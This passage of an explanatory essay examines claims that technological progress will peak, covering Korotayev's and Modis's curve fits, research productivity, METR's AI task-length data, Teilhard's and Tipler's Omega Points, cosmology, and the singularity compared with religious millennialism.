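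The futurist David LePoire, whom Korotayev quotes, also expects change to stop accelerating. His reasons are the rising cost of energy, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics, and the money societies must spend repairing the environment. But LePoire notes that only half of all discoveries have been made by the inflection point of a logistic curve. There have been three great phases so far (life, humanity and technological civilisation), so he suggests that three more may follow. He thinks the next will include human enhancement through biotechnology and computers, which would place the posthuman transition after the peak of progress.

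Korotayev argues by analogy that progress will start to slow, as population growth did. A hyperbola has no inflection point, so the fitted curve is not evidence of a coming slowdown. The fit could support his reading only by showing that a single law has governed change on Earth for billions of years, and it does not show this.

### How to get a perfect fit

Modis acknowledged the weaknesses of his data. One of the timelines had no dates, so he supplied them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class. Because each milestone is the average of a cluster, the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs is dated about 55 million years ago, more than ten million years too late. Korotayev, too, had "serious doubts" about the choice and dating of many milestones until he saw how well the curves fitted.

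The people who compile such lists also remember recent events better than ancient ones. Playing devil's advocate, Modis describes being told that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether anyone would know what Facebook was in a thousand years. If events fade from memory over time, he wrote, this alone could explain the pattern, and there might be no acceleration at all. Independent sources do not remove this bias, because Modis and Panov looked back from the same few years.

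Such a bias produces a hyperbola through simple arithmetic. A chronicler might list events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before some final date, leaving gaps of 9,000, 900 and 90 years. One divided by each gap equals the same constant, about 1.11, divided by the time remaining at the start of that gap, so a hyperbola fits perfectly, with an R² of 1. The fit reflects only the chronicler's habit of choosing ten times fewer events per century for each tenfold step into the past.

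Even a less regular list of milestones gives a good fit, because the two quantities Korotayev compares are not independent. One is the time from a milestone to the singularity, and the other is calculated from the gap between that milestone and the next. The gap cannot be longer than the time remaining, so milestones close to the singularity must be followed by short gaps.

The numerator depends mainly on how finely the compiler divides history. Modis's 27 milestones run from 10 billion years to about 34 years before 2029. If they were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each would be 2.1 times closer to 2029 than the one before, and the numerator would be 1.9. With half as many milestones, it would be 1.3.

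R² can also be high despite large errors. If the formula for Modis's list were exact, multiplying the frequency of milestones by the time remaining would always give 2.05. The result is 1.3 after the first stone tools and 3.0 after the first mammals. These errors hardly affect R² because the frequencies differ by a factor of about 100 million between the beginning and end of the list, so a formula can score highly by getting only the overall trend right.

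*Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2023) is a later and even more striking example. It applied nearly the same method to the phases of the early universe, such as the quark epoch and the formation of the first atomic nuclei. The fitted curve shows development slowing down, with an R² of 0.999996. But physicists date these phases at intervals of several powers of ten, such as 10⁻³⁶, 10⁻³² and 10⁻¹² seconds after the Big Bang. When a phase ends vastly later than it began, its length is almost equal to its end date, and its midpoint is about half that. The frequency is then about 0.5 divided by the time at the midpoint, whatever happened during the phase. Korotayev's fitted numerator was 0.549.

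The agreement between the final dates is less remarkable than it looks. Both lists of milestones stop in the 1990s with a last gap of about 40 or 45 years, so the curves have to reach infinity within a few decades of then. Von Foerster's date comes from different data but is not very precise. The interactive page *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with doomsday around 2100 and k = 1.17 also fits the population estimates reasonably well.

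### More researchers, fewer results from each

Economists look for a slowdown more directly, by comparing the growth that research produces with the number of researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) defined research productivity as the percentage growth of a technology, or of the whole economy's productivity, divided by the number of researchers. For computer chips, growth stayed at about 35 percent a year from the early 1970s, as Moore's law requires, but by 2014 it took 18 times as many researchers. In the US economy as a whole, the number of researchers had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

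Progress has not necessarily peaked just because each researcher contributes less, since its speed is the number of researchers multiplied by what each contributes. Moore's law continued for decades because the number of researchers rose as fast as their individual contributions fell. However, the number of human researchers cannot double every 13 years forever, because population growth is ending. If nothing replaces them, percentage growth will fall. The models of automated research are about whether machines can replace them.

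The result also depends on measuring progress in percentages. Thomas Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity in the United States and many other countries has risen more like a straight line than an exponential. If the economy gains the same amount every year, its percentage growth must fall as the total grows, and so must research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it. In that case, yearly gains are constant, so the FAQ's moment of fastest progress doesn't exist.

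Other researchers have studied the character of discoveries rather than their economic effects. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, used citations to measure whether new work replaces what came before it. A paper scores high if later authors cite it without also citing the works it was based on. Average scores fell steeply in every field between 1945 and 2010. But Holst, Algaba, Tori and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced much of the fall to papers whose references were missing from the database. Such papers automatically get the highest possible score and are more common among older records, so the fall is weak evidence of a slowdown.

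The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, judged technology by its effect on ordinary lives. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, saw the arrival of electricity, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, radio, television and antibiotics. Nordmann thought the inventions of his own lifetime had made far less difference. His comparison is useful because it counters the bias towards recent events. It also suggests that, for people in rich countries, progress may have peaked in the first half of the twentieth century.

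But the comparison favours inventions that a household can acquire only once, such as electric light and clean water. For families in much of Asia, where these arrived within the last fifty years, the same test would put the peak much later. Nordmann was also writing in 2008, before most people had a smartphone and long before AI could do research.

### The evidence from AI

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has produced the most detailed record of AI's recent progress. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on software and reasoning tasks, then gave the tasks to AI models released since 2019. They measured the length of task each model could complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. That length had doubled about every seven months, from a few seconds to about an hour in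 early 2025, and the doublings seemed to be getting faster. At the seven-month pace, it would have reached eight hours by December 2026. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has been at least about that fast.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes that growth is exponential and fits METR's data with a sigmoid whose inflection point has already passed. The paper also proposes treating language models' gains from better basic training and from better reasoning as separate S-curves, in which case a surge in one could look like lasting exponential growth. This concern is reasonable, since much of the recent improvement came from training models to reason.

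But the sigmoid implies a ceiling on the hours of human work a model can do, and no one has explained why a model that can do a day's work could never do a month's. The estimate of that ceiling comes from the bend in a few years of data. Even if the fit is right about this measure, it is weak evidence about technology as a whole.

Benchmark scores have the opposite problem, because they can't exceed 100 percent. Scores on any benchmark that models eventually master therefore follow an S-curve, even if the models' abilities are growing exponentially. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Todd had predicted a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 percent by September. Progress on FrontierMath must now slow, because only 6 percentage points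 remain.

Todd found that nearly everyone who made forecasts over the previous 18 months underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate track records, were among the furthest off. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July. These errors don't show where AI is on its curve, because forecasters who expect steady growth will be too cautious anywhere on the steep part of a sigmoid, including just after its inflection point.

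Mathematics is the clearest case of a field moving faster than ever. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was among the most famous open problems in the subject. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

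A mathematical proof, unlike most scientific results, needs no laboratory, patients or factory, and here even the checking was automatic. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing.

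Overall progress can slow even while one field advances at record speed. Suppose that mathematics and software account for 5 percent of all progress and become ten times as fast. If everything else slows by 20 percent, the total still speeds up by 26 percent, but if everything else slows by half, the total falls slightly. Nobody knows the right weight for each field, and the weights would change if software began to speed up other fields. There is now strong evidence that AI and mathematics are moving faster than before, but no comparable evidence for technology as a whole.

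In the replies printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil and Vinge both denied that a slowdown outside computing would matter. Kurzweil complained that economic output, population and car accidents have nothing to do with his thesis, which is about information technology. He also thought that computing could still improve trillions-fold before reaching physical limits. Vinge thought the critical question was how much computing power and what software superhuman intelligence requires. Both men reasonably defended their own definitions, but their replies don't help to date the peak of progress as a whole.

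### Why early data cannot locate the turning point

Logistic curves with very different ceilings are almost identical at first, as the example with four ceilings showed. The ceiling K affects the curve only by lowering the percentage growth rate below its original value r, and when technology is at 3 percent of its ceiling, the growth rate is still 97 percent of r. Modis calculated that an S-curve has to reach 13 percent of its ceiling before the matching exponential is 15 percent above it, a gap he considered large enough to tell them apart.

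Suppose that r is exactly 10 percent a year and the true ceiling is 100. Suppose also that an observer knows the curve is logistic and can measure the current growth rate to within 0.3 percentage points, which is better information than anyone has about technology.

| True level | Growth rate | Estimated ceiling | Estimated time to the peak | True time to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.7% | 50 to infinity | 28 years to never | 35 years |
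| 10 | 9.0% | 77 to 143 | 19 to 26 years | 22 years |
| 50 | 5.0% | 94 to 106 | within about a year of today | now |

At the lowest level, the observer cannot rule out endless exponential growth. The observer can date the peak precisely only when it has arrived. The estimates are much worse if r is also uncertain or the curve is not symmetrical.

An S-curve that Modis fitted to world population from 1900 to 2009 levels off during this century, but one he fitted to data from the time of Christ to 2000 rises to a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in 2700. He put the uncertainty of the second ceiling at up to 75 percent, but the two ceilings differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The longer series does not show the slowdown because its points are 50 years apart.

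Some of his other forecasts can now be checked. A curve fitted to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 correctly implied that they would level off at about 2.3 percent of all deaths by the mid-1990s. But several of the ceilings he predicted were too low. He expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to stall at 33 percent of the population, with a second wave of growth only after a lull of about ten years. By 2025 the International Telecommunication Union estimated that three quarters of all people were online. He also expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold from its level in 2012, when a leading Intel chip had about 3 billion. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor from 2022, has 80 billion.

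Even a clear peak may not be the last. Modis used American oil production as a model case of exponential growth that turned into an S-curve. The curve of total oil produced has its inflection point in the year of greatest annual output, which seemed to be 1970. Annual output then declined for most of four decades, fitting the curve well. But companies learned to extract oil from shale, and in 2018 the United States produced more than it had in 1970.

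## The Omega Point and why it is confused with the singularity

An Omega Point is the end of history, so nothing could follow it, whereas a peak in the rate of progress may be followed by a higher one. For Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, the Omega Point was the final union of all minds with God. For Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University in New Orleans, it is the last moment of a collapsing universe, by which time life will have thought infinitely many thoughts. Neither version is a moment when progress is fastest before it slows, or the transition from humans to posthumans.

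### Teilhard's convergence

Teilhard believed that evolution has a direction. *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism* (Steinhart, 2008) quotes Teilhard's definition of complexity: a thing is more complex if it has more parts and they are more tightly organised. Matter has formed atoms, then molecules, cells and animals with brains, and Teilhard thought that consciousness increased at each step. He thought that even atoms had a rudimentary inner life, an idea Steinhart rejects.

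Before humans existed, the branches of the tree of life kept spreading apart. Teilhard thought that humans reversed this because they can reflect, meaning that they know that they know. Reflective beings talk to and learn from one another, so human groups grew together instead of splitting into separate species. They formed what he called the noosphere, a layer of thought that covers the Earth just as the biosphere is a layer of life.

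Teilhard de Chardin, in *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947), described the noosphere as a body with organs. Schools and libraries serve as its heredity by passing on what genes cannot. Machines free people from manual labour, and he thought the unemployed should move into research instead of back into factories. Radio, television and the first electronic computers were linking human brains into a "Brain of brains".

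He argued that this process must have an end, because "Every cone has an apex." The first humans had each become able to reflect on themselves, and in the final state humanity as a whole would do the same at a single point. He wrote that reaching this state "may yet take several million years".

For Teilhard, Omega is more than the last stage of this process because it already exists. He believed that only love could unite people without crushing them, and that nobody can love something that lies only in the remote future. He also thought that Omega, which he identified with God, had to be outside space and time, or it would perish with the Earth.

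In 1997 Sandberg wrote of a "Borg-de Chardin" singularity "where we all become one", after the Borg, the collective mind in *Star Trek*. But Teilhard had denied that minds would dissolve into Omega like a grain of salt, and held that they would become more distinct as they united. He imagined two endings. In one, disease, hunger and hatred have almost disappeared and humanity converges in peace. In the other, good and evil grow together until the noosphere splits, and only part of it reaches Omega as the planet dies.

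A reader can easily accept the beginning of this account without the end. Communications have tied people more closely together, but a network can grow denser forever without a centre, and the cone is only a comparison. Teilhard was also sure that humanity would not die out early, because the universe would then be absurd, but that is a reason to hope for Omega rather than evidence that it will come.

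### Tipler's collapsing universe

Tipler took the name from Teilhard and the mechanism from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He and the astrophysicist John Barrow first set out the theory in a 1986 book on cosmology. Tipler (1994), in *The Physics of Immortality*, wrote that he had begun his career as a convinced atheist, and now thought that physicists could infer God's existence by calculation. He regards a person as a machine and the soul as a program that runs on the brain, so life can continue on any hardware that can run the program. The theory has six steps:

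1. The universe is closed, which means that its volume is finite but it has no edge, like the surface of a ball with one more dimension. Gravity eventually stops its expansion and pulls everything back together.
2. Robot probes that build copies of themselves spread life through the whole universe.
3. The collapse is chaotic, so small pushes have large effects, and life uses them to steer it. If a disturbance doubles at every stage, it is about 10³⁰ times larger after 100 stages.
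4. Life makes the universe shrink faster in one direction than in the others, and changes the direction repeatedly.
5. This supplies unlimited energy, which life uses for unlimited computation.
6. Life simulates everyone who has ever died.

One of the two purposes of the uneven collapse in the fourth step is to allow communication across the universe. In an even collapse, signals from distant regions would not arrive before the end, so life could not act as a whole. If the universe shrinks along one axis at a time, light can cross it repeatedly.

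The other purpose is to supply energy. In an even collapse, halving the size of the universe doubles the energy of every particle of light. But it also doubles the temperature, and erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The energy available and the energy needed for computing rise together, so life gains no computing capacity.

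Unevenness changes this. In the standard equations, the energy density of shear, the uneven motion, grows as 1/R⁶, where R is the average size of the universe. The volume shrinks as R³, so the total shear energy grows as 1/R³, while the energy needed to erase a bit grows only as 1/R. The number of bits that life has enough energy to process therefore grows as 1/R². It quadruples every time the universe halves in size and has no upper limit.

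The same sensitivity that lets life steer the collapse also magnifies its mistakes. After 100 doublings, an error of one part in 10³⁰ would be as large as the intended effect, so life would need nearly perfect knowledge of the whole universe. Tipler expects life to succeed because it must do so to survive. But that need does not guarantee success, since species have gone extinct, including some whose fossils Teilhard studied.

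### Infinitely many thoughts before the end

Life also needs enough time to use the energy. Let s be the time left before the end, and suppose life thinks at a rate of A/s, where A is a constant. Each time s halves, life has the same number of thoughts (A ln 2). Since s can halve infinitely often, the total is infinite. If the rate grew only as 1/√s, the total would be finite.

In the first case, nobody would experience the end, because everyone would always have infinitely many thoughts still to come. Sandberg notes in his 2010 survey that Tipler's universe lasts a finite time by the clock but an infinite subjective time, and that "there is literally no 'after'". In its review of Tipler's book, the London Review of Books likewise explains that "in a crucial sense" intelligent life will have lasted forever.

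The formula A/s is a hyperbola, the same type of curve that Korotayev fitted to the milestones of history. His curve reaches infinity in 2029, but the world will presumably go on, so the formula must fail at that point. Tipler can take the infinity literally because in his theory the universe ends at the moment the formula reaches it.

Progress in Tipler's universe therefore has no inflection point, because it keeps getting faster until the end. If he were right, Eder and McCluskey would be wrong that the speed of light and Planck's constant must eventually slow progress. Those constants limit how much information can be stored, but in his universe the energy rises so fast that the limit rises too. People inside that universe might not even measure any acceleration, since their progress would be steady if they learned the same amount from every thought and measured time in thoughts.

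Tipler expected the universe to last at least another 100 billion years. About 61 halvings of the remaining time lead from there to the last second, and about 144 more lead to the last 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the Planck time. Physicists have no tested theory of what happens on shorter scales. Only about 205 equal portions of thought fit in before then, so the infinite total depends entirely on unknown physics. This is a weakness, but Tipler accepts it. In a defence published in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, he wrote that almost all the computation will happen when the universe is smaller than the Planck length. He added that the investor Peter Thiel had given him money to build an apparatus to test one of the theory's consequences.

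### How Tipler would raise the dead

Tipler used the Bekenstein bound, the limit on stored information, to argue that resurrection is possible. A person who weighs 70 kilograms and fits within a radius of one metre can contain at most about 2 × 10⁴⁵ bits. The number of possible people is therefore finite, though it has more than 10⁴⁴ digits. A computer without limits could simulate all of them, including everyone who has died, without any record of who had lived.

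Tipler thought that such a simulation would be the same person because he believed a person is a pattern, not a particular set of atoms. This was his answer to a medieval puzzle from Thomas Aquinas, who asked how God could resurrect a cannibal if every atom in the cannibal's body belonged to someone else. When a historian described the puzzle at a conference in 1990, the audience of theologians laughed, but Tipler thought Aquinas had found the central problem. If a person is a pattern, two people can share atoms without either losing their identity.

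This solves the cannibal problem but creates another. If the final computer runs every possible person, it also runs a vast number who never lived, including people who share your memories up to yesterday but have a different today. Nothing in the method identifies which of them actually lived. The minds at the end would also have to want to simulate the dead, and unlimited power does not determine what they would want.

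### Ingdahl's question and Sandberg's definitions

On 4 September 2001, in *Questions about the Singularity*, Waldemar Ingdahl asked the Extropians' list whether transhumanists should use the idea of a singularity at all. He wrote that the term "comes from Teilhard de Chardins thoughts of the Omega- point" and from "the tiplerite tradition", though he had also seen less mystical definitions (Ingdahl, 2001). He suspected that the idea was Christian eschatology. He also objected that the Omega Point is inert and so could not be eudaimonia, the ancient Greek ideal of a flourishing life, because virtue requires action.

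Sandberg replied the next day that Ingdahl had confused two ideas, and quoted definitions from his own website. The Omega Point is a possible future state in which intelligence controls the whole universe and the amount of information it processes and stores approaches infinity. The singularity is a future moment or short period in which humanity's deliberate development of itself "accelerates enormously", so that people today cannot reliably imagine what lies beyond it.

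On these definitions, the singularity has a future after it, and the beings who live then do not know everything. They could reach an Omega Point at once only with some "magical technology", which Sandberg thought very unlikely for physical reasons. He also corrected his definition of an Omega Point to a limit that information approaches, rather than a state that anyone occupies. This answers Ingdahl's point about virtue, because rebuilding the universe on the way to that limit would involve "tremendous action" and infinitely many challenges, which would leave plenty of room for a flourishing life.

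Ingdahl also got the history wrong, since neither Ulam nor Vinge took the word "singularity" from an Omega Point. But Sandberg's definition of the singularity also differs from the FAQ's, because it combines acceleration with a limit to prediction and leaves out the slowdown, although he had listed the inflection point as a separate meaning three years earlier.

### Was Teilhard's Omega linked to acceleration?

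Sandberg also told Ingdahl that Teilhard "never really proposed the singularity", because his Omega was a singular moment "not linked to any acceleration". Teilhard's writings contradict the claim about acceleration. In the 1947 essay, he wrote that machines were "accelerating and multiplying their own growth", since each new machine depends on the others, and that economic and mental ties were enveloping people "at ever increasing speed". In his main book, he described an "almost explosive acceleration" in the growth of mind and expected the long period before the end to be one of acceleration. He also suggested that thought might improve the organ that does the thinking, which is close to the feedback loop that Good described in 1965.

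He also thought that acceleration could end in something different in kind. His essay *The Transformation and Continuation in Man of the Mechanism of Evolution* gives the example of an aircraft that accelerates along a runway until it flies.

Steinhart goes too far in the other direction when he calls Teilhard "almost surely the first" to discuss technological progress accelerating to a singularity in which human intelligence becomes superintelligence. He says he is updating Teilhard, chiefly by replacing consciousness with computation, so some of the resemblance to today's singularity comes from the update. Teilhard thought the individual human brain might already have reached its limit, and that further growth would come from joining minds together.

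Kurzweil's singularity still differs from Teilhard's Omega in requiring acceleration, because fast change is part of what Kurzweil means by the term. If technology stopped speeding up tomorrow, the singularity would not happen, whereas Omega would be the same event at a later date. Teilhard also warned his readers not to expect the Earth to transform itself within a generation.

By 2010 Sandberg had added Teilhard to his survey under "phase transition", a shift to a new form of organisation. This category suits Omega less well than it suits planetization, Teilhard's term for the joining of humanity into one organised whole, which he thought had already begun. Planetization happens within history and has millions of years after it, as a singularity should, whereas Omega has no later phase on Earth.

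### Four events compared

| | Inflection point | Posthuman transition | Teilhard's Omega Point | Tipler's Omega Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | When progress is fastest, at an unknown date | No date in the definition, though forecasters often say this century | Perhaps several million years from now | The end of the universe, at least 100 billion years from now |
| What becomes infinite | Nothing | Nothing | No measurable quantity, though union and complexity reach their maximum | Energy, stored information and the number of thoughts |
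| What follows | Slower progress | A history with posthumans in it | Nothing on Earth, as minds leave space and time | Nothing, as time ends |
| Role of God | None | None | God is Omega, already exists and draws evolution forward | God is the final state, which physicists can study |
| What would refute it | Progress that accelerates forever, or stays at its top speed | Human extinction without posthuman successors, or people staying as they are | Humanity dying out before it unites | A universe that never collapses |

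The last row shows that the two Omega Points differ in how they can be tested. If humanity has not united in a million years, Teilhard's forecast could still come true later, and if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to observe that the forecast failed. Tipler's theory makes a claim about the universe that astronomers can test now.

### Where the confusion comes from

Physicists used the word "singularity" before futurists did. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking used it for places where matter is crushed to a point and the curvature of space and time becomes infinite, such as the centre of a black hole. The final moment of Tipler's universe is a singularity in this sense. Krüger (2021), in *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, credits Vinge's 1983 magazine column with first connecting the physicists' singularity to the technological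 one. Vinge meant only a comparison, but Tipler's book about the future of intelligence describes an actual physical singularity.

Many transhumanists did read him. Steinhart lists Moravec among the writers who took up ideas from Barrow and Tipler, and thinks that many others work within Teilhard's framework without knowing where it came from. In Hanson's 1998 discussion, the novelist David Brin asked what type of singularity would be desirable. He brought up Teilhard's union of all minds and said that Tipler wrote of a similar destiny. Three years later, Ingdahl referred to a "tiplerite tradition" without explaining the term.

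Tipler himself has linked the two events. Tipler (2012) argued in *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity* that the laws of physics make the technological singularity inevitable, because any life can survive only if it occurs. Danaylov (2013) interviewed him about both kinds of singularity in *Frank J. Tipler*. Krüger quotes Tipler's answers, including a forecast that the computer science singularity would come this century. Tipler regarded it as a small event on the way to the cosmic one.

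His argument shows that an Omega Point requires minds that run on other hardware, because bodies of flesh could not survive the heat of a collapsing universe. But such minds could also exist without an Omega Point, in a universe that expands forever. The argument also does not establish when they will exist, since a need that becomes pressing in 100 billion years does not show that anyone will meet it before 2100.

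Tipler's reassurance about artificial intelligence has a similar gap. He claimed that an ethical system built into science and rationality would stop machines from destroying humanity even if they wanted to. But his theory requires only that some form of life survive to the end of the universe, and machines that had wiped out every human could steer its collapse just as well. In the interview, he expected uploaded humans and artificial intelligences to replace "human meat".

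Ray Kurzweil has probably spread the confusion furthest. His 2005 book divides the history of the universe into six epochs:

1. Physics and chemistry
2. Biology
3. Brains
4. Technology
5. The merger of biology and technology
6. The universe "wakes up"

Steinhart found that Teilhard's writings fit this outline closely. In the sixth epoch, intelligence spreads from Earth and fills the matter and energy of the universe, which sounds much like an Omega Point. But Kurzweil's singularity belongs to the fifth epoch, when people merge with their machines. Intelligence that left Earth in 2045 at the speed of light would take about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy.

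Kurzweil's last epoch is also less final than either Omega Point. He wrote that evolution moves towards our conception of God, "albeit never reaching this ideal". Steinhart therefore calls his view a somewhat weaker Omega Point theory. Journalists have had little reason to keep these distinctions. Motherboard's *The Jesuit Priest Who Believed in God and the Singularity* attributes belief in the singularity to Teilhard in its headline, and Wiley (2017), in *Theologies of Information*, pairs him with Kurzweil and "the coming singularity".

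### A universe that may never collapse

The cosmologist George Ellis called Tipler's book "a masterpiece of pseudoscience" in a 1994 *Nature* review quoted in *Colonising the Galaxies*. Ellis thought that Tipler had presented an undergraduate joke as a serious theory. In *Something to Offend Everyone*, York thought the book challenged physics, theology and apparently common sense, but found it stimulating and well presented. Ellis's description is unfair in one respect, because Tipler's theory requires the universe to collapse, and observations can contradict that.

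In 1998 two teams of astronomers measuring the distances of exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Physicists call the unknown cause dark energy. It makes up about 70 percent of the energy in the universe today, and matter makes up nearly all the rest.

Our universe is spatially flat to within the accuracy of measurement. In a flat universe, the square of the expansion rate is proportional to the total energy density, so expansion can stop only if that density falls to zero. When the universe has doubled in size, matter will be an eighth as dense as it is today. If the density of dark energy stays constant, however, the expansion rate will fall toward about 84 percent of its present value (the square root of 0.7) and remain there. A slight curvature would not change this, so the universe could be closed, as Tipler's first step requires, and still expand forever.

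Tipler answered that life will stop the acceleration. He proposed that future beings will get their energy by annihilating ordinary matter, and that doing this on a large enough scale will cancel dark energy. Nobody has observed the process he proposed. His answer also makes the theory much harder to test, because if life will change the expansion later, no measurement of today's expansion can count against the theory.

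Newer observations have made a collapse somewhat less unlikely. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps millions of galaxies to measure how fast the universe expanded at different times. Its 2024 and 2025 results, combined with other data, suggested that dark energy is getting weaker. The strength of the 2025 evidence ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which exploding stars the researchers included. Chance alone would produce a signal that strong in about one in 200 cases at the low end and one in 40,000 at the high end. Physicists usually want 5 standard deviations before they announce a discovery.

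Weaker dark energy is not enough to make the universe collapse. The formula that DESI's researchers fitted to their data lets the density of dark energy fall towards zero but never below it. In a flat universe the total density then stays positive, so expansion slows but never stops. The universe could collapse only if the density of dark energy became negative.

Some theories allow the universe to collapse. In 2025 the physicist Henry Tye and two colleagues fitted the observations with a model in which part of the dark energy is a negative constant. In their best fit, the universe lasts 33 billion years, so it would end about 20 billion years from now. Other models fit the same observations without a collapse.

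Even a collapse of this kind would not meet the requirements of Tipler's theory, which needs a closed universe and life that spreads through all of it in time to steer the collapse. Measurements allow our universe to be closed only if it curves so gently that its far side is at least several hundred billion light-years away. Light leaving Earth today would cover only a small part of that distance in the 20 billion years before Tye's collapse, and probes would be slower.

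## The singularity as a secular belief in the end times

Most people who expect a singularity have no interest in an Omega Point. Critics still suspect them of using technical language to express a religious hope that the present world will soon end and a perfect one will replace it. Scholars call this expectation millennialism, after the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, and apply the word to similar beliefs in any tradition. Eschatology is a broader term for any doctrine about the last things. Tipler's theory is eschatological but not millennialist, because the end it describes is at least 100 billion years away.

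### How well each definition fits

Norman Cohn, who studied the revolutionary sects of medieval Europe, gave a classic definition, which the encyclopedia article *New Religious Movements* quotes. Millennialists expect a salvation that is:

- collective, so that the faithful enjoy it together
- terrestrial, on this earth and not in a heaven elsewhere
- imminent, which means both soon and sudden
- total, bringing perfection and not just an improvement
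- miraculous, with supernatural help

Newer movements led scholars to loosen two of these conditions. Members of Heaven's Gate, who killed themselves near San Diego in 1997, expected salvation aboard a spacecraft. Some believers in UFOs expect superhuman aliens, acting within natural laws, to help save people. The article therefore allows salvation to be heavenly and replaces "supernatural" with "superhuman". CDAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism*, an entry in a dictionary of apocalyptic movements, credits the scholar Catherine Wessinger with an influential definition of this wider kind. A singularity that obeyed every law of physics could still be millennialist under that definition.

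Another encyclopedia article, *Millenarism*, adds that believers regard the change as final, and history as the working out of a predetermined plan.

| Definition | Imminent? | Collective salvation? | Total? | This-worldly? | Higher power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection point (Eder and McCluskey) | Not by definition, though they gave 2035 as a common guess | No, everyone lives through it but it saves nobody | No, only the speed of progress changes | Yes | No |
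| Acceleration (Kurzweil) | Yes, around 2045 | Yes | Yes, it changes even death | Yes | A law of evolution, which people carry out |
| Prediction horizon | It is always some way ahead | No, it only limits what people know | Nobody can say | Yes | No |
| Superintelligence (Vinge) | Yes, by 2030 | It affects everyone, perhaps fatally | Yes | Yes | Yes, the new minds |
| Posthuman transition (More) | Probably this century | Yes, but in stages | Yes, for those who change | Yes, though uploads would live in computers | No, people change themselves |

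Of the versions of the singularity, Kurzweil's most closely resembles a belief in the end times. *New Religious Movements* distinguishes catastrophic millennialism, in which violence destroys the old order, from progressive millennialism, in which people build the new order themselves by following a divine or superhuman plan. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns resembles such a plan. People do the work, but he told Max More that stopping it was "essentially impossible".

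Vinge's version of the singularity has the most obvious higher power, but he does not promise salvation. He said in 1998 that his singularity did not rule out the destruction of humanity. A disaster with nothing better after it is not millennialism under any of these definitions.

The inflection-point definition is the least like a belief in the end times. It involves no higher power or salvation, and history continues at a slower pace. Still, Platt's long-lasting steady society is closer than endless acceleration to the thousand years in Revelation, which are also a long, settled period after a great upheaval. But Platt added the steady society himself. The FAQ's definition covers only the speed of progress, so it is equally compatible with a miserable plateau.

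### Apocalyptic AI

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci has made the most detailed case for the comparison, in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books about robotics and artificial intelligence.

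His method is to compare texts. On one side are ancient works such as Revelation, Paul's letters and 4 Ezra, and on the other are mainly two books by Moravec and two by Kurzweil. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, described the parallels in more detail:

| Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies make minds slow, forgetful and mortal |
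| God will soon defeat evil, as he planned | Evolution will soon overcome the body, as its course requires |
| The saved receive glorified bodies | People upload their minds into machines |
| God raises the dead | Computers simulate the dead so exactly that they live again |
| A new kingdom without evil | A virtual world, and then a universe that thinks |

In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) describe a further parallel in the order of events. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God destroys it and creates the New Jerusalem. In Moravec's books, machines first give people a comfortable life on Earth and later replace biological life altogether.

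Any one of these parallels would be weak evidence, since a cancer researcher is also dissatisfied with the human body and hopes for a world without one of its defects. Together they make a strong case, because Moravec and Kurzweil expect both an end to death and the return of the dead, within decades, through a process they consider inevitable. Some believers have also used religious language. Kurzweil called the work a "spiritual quest", and Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 of a "Techno-Rapture", a name taken from the Rapture, when many evangelical Christians believe Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven.

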